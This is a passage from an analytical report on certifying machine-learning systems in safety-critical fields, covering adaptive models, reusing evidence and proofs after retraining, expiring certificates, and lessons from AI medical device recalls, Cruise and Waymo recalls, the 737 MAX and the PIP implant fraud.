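All of these procedures work best if the model changes in separate steps, with time for tests between them. An adaptive model keeps changing without those pauses. If 500 aircraft each carried a sign reader that learned each day from that day's pictures, they would produce 182,500 versions a year. Testing each version on 30,000 pictures, enough to support a failure rate of one in 10,000, would take about 5.5 billion labelled pictures. An attacker could also influence the model after approval by showing it altered signs.

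For these reasons most regimes exclude adaptive models or leave them for later. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their devices after authorisation even though the models could learn. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, neither bans adaptive models nor explains how to approve them. According to the draft, these models may need additional considerations, which it does not cover comprehensively, and traceable versions of the model and training data are especially important for them.

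The IMDRF draft also mentions that a supposedly frozen device can perform worse if it relies on another company's general-purpose model and that company changes the model. The device maker may not know about the change. A contract that fixes the model version would prevent this, but the supplier must agree to keep the old version running.

Draft EU rules for medicine manufacture, known as Annex 22, are stricter and would allow only static models in critical applications. ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, objected that this would restrict innovation. It asked regulators to set expectations for continuously learning models instead of excluding them. It also criticised the split between critical and non-critical uses as too crude and said the draft does not define the "direct impact" on patients or products that makes a use critical.

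ISPE is right about the definition, since a company can't comply with a ban if it doesn't know which uses are critical. Its case for continuous learning is weaker. It suggests "appropriately self-validating models" but doesn't explain how a model could check itself without repeating its own mistakes. Drug factories have an advantage over aircraft, because a laboratory can test a batch of medicine before it ships. If that test reliably catches the model's mistakes, it could justify an exception. For most other uses, a company can collect data continuously, retrain offline, and test a frozen version before releasing it. This is slower but keeps most of the benefit of learning.

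### Which evidence survives?

Whatever the legal route, developers can save work by recording what each piece of evidence depends on. For the sign reader, two common changes would have these effects:

| Evidence | Retraining with extra pictures | New processor, same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain | Still valid | Still valid |
| Review of the original pictures | Still valid, but the new pictures need a review | Still valid |
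| Tests of the code that runs the network | Still valid if the architecture is the same | Repeat |
| Measured error rate | Repeat | Repeat on the new processor |
| Proofs about the network's output | Repeat or adapt | Check rounding and order of operations |
| Signed record of the training run | Needs a new record | Still valid |

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an assurance case in which each piece of evidence carries the exact configuration it applies to, an expiry date and a list of dependencies. When something changes, the assessor can find the affected evidence and leave the rest alone. The paper demonstrates the method on an invented customer-refund program and states that nobody has validated it in practice. Its weak point is that the list of dependencies may be incomplete. If the developers forget to record that a test relied on a certain camera lens, replacing the lens will not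 mark the test as invalid. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem.

Developers can keep a regression set, a collection of cases that every new version has to pass. It should contain past failures and the situations in which a mistake would be most dangerous, but these old cases don't reveal new kinds of failure. On a large general test set, nearly every update causes some negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Developers therefore need to limit the rate of negative flips there and can reserve zero tolerance for the critical cases.

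Developers can also run both versions on a large number of unlabelled pictures and have people label only those on which the versions disagree. If the versions agree on 97% of 100,000 pictures, people have to label 3,000. Those labels are enough to calculate how much the error rate changed, because pictures on which the versions agree don't affect the difference. They don't reveal mistakes the two versions share.

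### Reusing a proof

A formal proof can sometimes survive retraining. Take the small network from the account of formal verification, with h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x) and y = h₁ + h₂. The requirement was that y never exceeds 2.5 for x between −1 and 1, and the proof split the inputs at x = 0. Suppose retraining changes the output to

y = 1.1h₁ + 1.05h₂

The same split still works. Below 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so y is at most 2.1. Above 0, both are at most 1, so y is at most 2.15. The verifier only has to recalculate the limits, without searching for a good split again.

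On a real network, finding the splits can take most of the verification time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that stores the splits as a tree and starts from that tree when the network changes. The paper proves that the old tree is sufficient for small enough changes to the last layer. The experiments also cover changes throughout the network, and include the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

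*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proves the property in advance for a whole range of weights. If both output weights in the small network lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the output is at most 2.2, so every retrained version within that range meets the requirement without a new proof. If the second weight rises to 1.3, the old proof no longer applies, and the output at x = −1 is 2.6.

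A certificate could state the range of weights for which a property has been proved, and software could check in seconds whether a new version falls within it. The certificate could also let an adaptive model learn within that range. But wider ranges produce looser bounds on the network's output, and in a network with millions of weights, the range that still permits a proof may be too narrow for useful learning. A network retrained from random starting weights will almost certainly fall outside it. The method also covers only the original property, so a proof about small pixel changes could still hold after an update even if the network no longer recognizes a type of road sign.

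### Certificates that expire

Aviation already has a rule under which approval lapses unless the company shows that it should stand. The rule is in DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools, such as a program that checks test coverage. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* summarises it, a company can reuse a qualified tool without further work if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged. If only the environment has changed, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the company must requalify it, to an extent that depends on an impact analysis.

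*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* proposes the same default for documents that govern AI systems, such as the standing instructions given to a language model. Each document would list the events that end its validity, a date by which it must be reviewed regardless, and the person responsible. The paper presents DO-330 as an analogy, not as a rule that already covers AI. The analogy is fairly good for an ML component, because the evidence for it also depends on its surroundings. It is weaker for impact analysis, which can trace a change through the code of a conventional tool.

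*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes making the certificate a digitally signed file with an expiry date. An authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious accident, a change in the law or a drop in the model's performance, and hospitals or insurers could check its status automatically. Each system would also receive scores from 0 to 100 for qualities such as "alignment" and "control", and every score would have to reach a threshold for the system to be approved. The signature would prove who issued the certificate, but not that the scores measure anything useful, and the expiry and revocation rules would work just as well without the scores.

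An expiry date alone is a poor trigger, because conditions may change the day after approval. The sign reader's certificate could instead lapse when an airport introduces a new sign design, or when dusk pictures exceed 10% of a monthly sample, which someone would have to collect. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, since such a decline is not a reportable event. A revocation rule that depends on such reports would often take effect too late.

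Revoking a certificate also requires a safe way to stop using the component. If a server marks a landing system's certificate as invalid during an approach, the aircraft can't just switch the system off. The authority would have to set a deadline, as it does in airworthiness directives, or the system would need a simpler function to take over.

### The cost of asking again

Every new review takes time, and the old model usually stays in use meanwhile. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 survey in which only seven of 35 notified bodies offered an audit within a year. They argue that slow and expensive re-approval kept obsolete systems in use too long, and that small companies could least afford it.

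Delaying an update for review can do more harm than the update would. Suppose the sign reader misses 4.6% of signs after the move to winter evenings, and a retrained version misses 2%. If the fleet passes 10,000 signs a month, it will miss 1,560 more signs during a six-month review than it would with the new version. The authority has to weigh this against the chance that the new version has a worse fault that the developers' tests missed. Certificates with fixed expiry dates could lengthen the queue, since reviewers would also have to examine unchanged models.

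An authority can often reduce the harm before it approves the update. For example, it can order operators to stop using the sign reader at dusk, which takes only days and doesn't depend on trusting the new model. This causes little disruption if pilots can read the signs themselves. Restricting use is a worse option for a hospital that has no specialist to replace the program, and that is where a change plan approved in advance helps most.

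The AI Act may give a provider a reason to leave a faulty model alone. Systems already on sale before the high-risk rules apply are exempt from them unless their design changes significantly, and a large retraining to correct the fault could count as such a change.

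## Where have approved systems failed, and what did approval miss?

Aviation authorities have approved so few trained models that there is hardly any record of how they fail. Medical devices and driverless cars have longer records, but the recall documents seldom establish whether a trained model was at fault. Two older cases that did not involve machine learning, an airliner and a breast implant, show more clearly how a dangerous product can have a valid approval.

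### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls when each device's recalls are counted separately. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions.

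Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share reported for all devices that the FDA cleared by comparison with an earlier device. This probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices are recent and have had less time for late recalls, which raises the share of early ones. The study's survival estimates, which allow for this, still show the yearly risk of recall falling by about half after the first year. They put the share of devices recalled at 3.4% in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that.

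Lee and colleagues also used the FDA's public summaries to sort devices by whether they reported no clinical validation, a test on past data, or a prospective trial. After they adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for validated devices (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of validated devices were recalled, about 10% of the others would be.

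The study can't show that missing validation caused the recalls. A company that skips clinical studies may also be careless in its engineering, and some companies may have run studies that the summaries leave out. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, perhaps partly because people find more faults in widely used products. The study adjusted for company type but not for how much each device was used.

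The study also counted recalls of whole devices, including 27 for physical or biochemical hazards. Recalling a scanner with an AI function because of a cracked part provides no evidence about the model. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found a similar link between missing clinical studies and recalls among 903 devices. The two samples must overlap heavily, so this is only partly independent support. The paper also estimated that incorrect use, which had occurred with 12 of 31 devices, roughly tripled the risk of recall, but the interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so there may be no effect.

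Better evidence before clearance would have caught some of these faults. A diagnostic error that affects one patient in 20 should appear about 15 times in a study of 300 patients, whereas an error that affects one in 5,000 would probably not appear at all. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, nearly all cleared devices lack a prospective study of patient outcomes.

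### Driverless cars that no federal authority had approved

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so there is no federal finding for a recall of a driverless car to contradict. California, however, requires permits for driverless cars, and in October 2023 it suspended those of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but still struck her. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side, for which the planned response was to pull over out of traffic, so the car drove on and dragged her along. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100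 million miles.

If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years. Road testing before launch could easily have missed it. A hazard analysis would have been more likely to catch it, because engineers can foresee that somebody may be under a car after a collision. They could have required the car to stay where it was unless it could rule that out.

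Recalls also depend on what the manufacturer tells the regulator. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to filing a false report.

Waymo's driverless cars were designed to stop for school buses and also to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", a group that included school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove past while the bus's lights were still flashing. The two rules had not caused this problem before the release. The fault was in all 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew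 of 12 citations and no collisions.

Tests of the new prediction method alone might have shown an improvement. A regression test of whole encounters with school buses, from stopping to moving off, would have had a good chance of exposing the conflict. These encounters are an obvious critical case because children cross the road during them.

Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Few prior-approval systems would have allowed such a fast repair. Waymo believed the fix was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

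The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, also records five other vehicles passing the bus. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterward, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Wilson (2026), *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*.

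In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected what might be impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, narrowed the operational design domain with weather controls and map changes (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It narrowed the domain again in June by restricting freeway driving, because the software could enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA. In November, days after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). These covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

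In both the school-bus and the flood recalls, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. A certificate for the accuracy of its image recognition could have been correct without revealing either fault.

### The 737 MAX: a function that outgrew its safety assessment

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved MCAS, conventional software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air becomes too steep. MCAS read that angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

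Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds. The stabiliser has to move further at low speeds because slower air exerts less force on the tail, so Boeing raised the limit for one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, described this in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. The team found that the safety assessments had not been consistently updated to reflect the change.

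Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the change to the FAA, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but certification engineers told the inspector general that they had been unaware of it, Courthouse News reported. MCAS had also received no detailed review early on because Boeing indicated that the system would seldom activate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

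The safety assessment also assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. The amount of evidence required depended partly on this assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the FAA.

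The MCAS software did what its requirements specified for the angle it was given, so a formal proof that the code met those requirements would not have prevented the crashes. Better design-time evidence very probably would have, and some of it already existed. A new hazard assessment of the stronger MCAS that used the simulator result and assumed the one sensor could fail would have made the design hard to defend.

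The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Boeing had applied to amend a type certificate from 1967, and the rules let it leave unassessed any parts of the aircraft that the changes did not affect. The international team found that this approach works for separate changes but does not adequately address their combined effects.

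### PIP: a certified quality system and the wrong silicone

Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and examined the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010.

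TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP hid the evidence of its fraud before the visits. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a patient argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice held that, under the law then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to inspect business records, test devices or visit unannounced, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The regulation that replaced that law requires an unannounced audit at least every five years, with tests on samples.

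The approved design did not include the industrial gel, so more evidence about the design would not have helped. The quality system certificate described how the company was supposed to work, and nobody at the notified body had checked what was inside the implants.

A substitution like this is easier to catch with a trained model than with silicone. An inspector can arrive without notice and check in seconds whether the installed file has the same cryptographic hash as the file the developers tested. Establishing that the developers labelled and checked their data as the written procedure requires is harder. A provider that followed the AI Act's quality management standard perfectly could still have a bad model.

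### Assessors who depend on the maker

PIP paid TÜV Rheinland for the assessment and could have taken its business to another notified body. At Boeing, many of the people who made findings for the FAA were Boeing employees, and the FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the 737 MAX. Such delegation is common around the world because manufacturers employ most of the experts.

According to the House committee's report, Boeing employees worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. The committee's staff acknowledged that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing had also given the FAA some documents that called MCAS new. They could not determine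 whether Boeing had meant to deceive when it withheld information from pilots.

The international team saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates but did not conclude that delegation is inherently unsafe. It found that the FAA's own engineers had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

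Machine learning will make independent assessment harder. An assessor who lacks the data, computing power or expertise to retrain or probe a model has to rely on the applicant's account of it. Independent test data would help, because a laboratory doesn't need to understand a model's weights to run it on pictures the developers have never seen. But someone other than the applicant has to choose the pictures, and the applicant should not be able to replace a laboratory that fails its model.

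Dependence on the maker is one of several causes that recur in these cases. The airport-sign reader could suffer from all of them:

| Cause | Earlier case | A similar failure in the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about use | Boeing expected pilots to react immediately | Pilots stop looking for signs themselves because the network is usually right |
| Change after the evidence was gathered | Boeing gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser | An airline's new system applies the brakes using a network approved only for reading signs aloud |
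| Evidence about process taken as evidence about product | TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system | Auditors approve the labelling procedure but never look at the labels |
| Assessor dependent on the maker | Boeing employees made findings for the FAA | The developers choose the test pictures |

A lower error rate would not remove any of these causes, and might make the first worse. The second is particularly easy to overlook because the network's weights, training records and measured accuracy would still match the certificate.

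### How far does aviation's safety record transfer?

Defenders of certification can cite an excellent safety record. When the international team reported in 2019, the five-year average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and accidents on US airlines had killed one passenger in more than ten years. If an average flight takes two hours, the worldwide rate is one fatal crash per 5 to 6 million flight hours from all causes, including weather and pilot error. This is compatible with the design objective of less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems per 10 million hours.

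The House committee's staff concluded the opposite, arguing that two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". That goes too far, since a process can work well in general and still have a dangerous gap. The international team said more cautiously that as systems become more complex, the rules are less likely to cover every situation, so compliance does not necessarily ensure safety.

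The airline safety record is weaker evidence for learned functions, partly because it reflects much more than certification. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers prevent many accidents, and airlines learn from each other's incidents. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people and ending a long run of good years for US airlines. Neither the collision nor the good years before it are mainly evidence about how the FAA approves designs, including software.

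A good safety record is also weak evidence that a new function is safe, even within one family of aircraft. Earlier models of the 737 had flown for half a century, but without MCAS, so their record could not reveal its flaws. A trained model would need its own record. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing that it causes at most one fatal crash in 3 million flights takes 9 million flights without one. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would need about 12 years to complete them, and the model could not change during that time.

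Some of the practices behind the record transfer to neural networks. Flight recorders can store the images a network received, and an authority can ground an aircraft whatever software it carries. Designers can also assume the network will fail on any given flight, as they must for any other single element.

Accidents involving neural networks will be harder to learn from than the MCAS crashes. Investigators traced those crashes to particular requirements, and Boeing changed the requirements so that the software compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. If a neural network made an error, investigators could replay the image that caused it but might never find out why that image did so.

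The first approvals will produce little evidence about safety, because authorities are starting with functions whose failure has minor effects. The Collins altitude adviser could fly for decades without contributing to an accident even if its suggestions were poor, so an accident-free record would be almost no evidence that a network can safely steer an aircraft.
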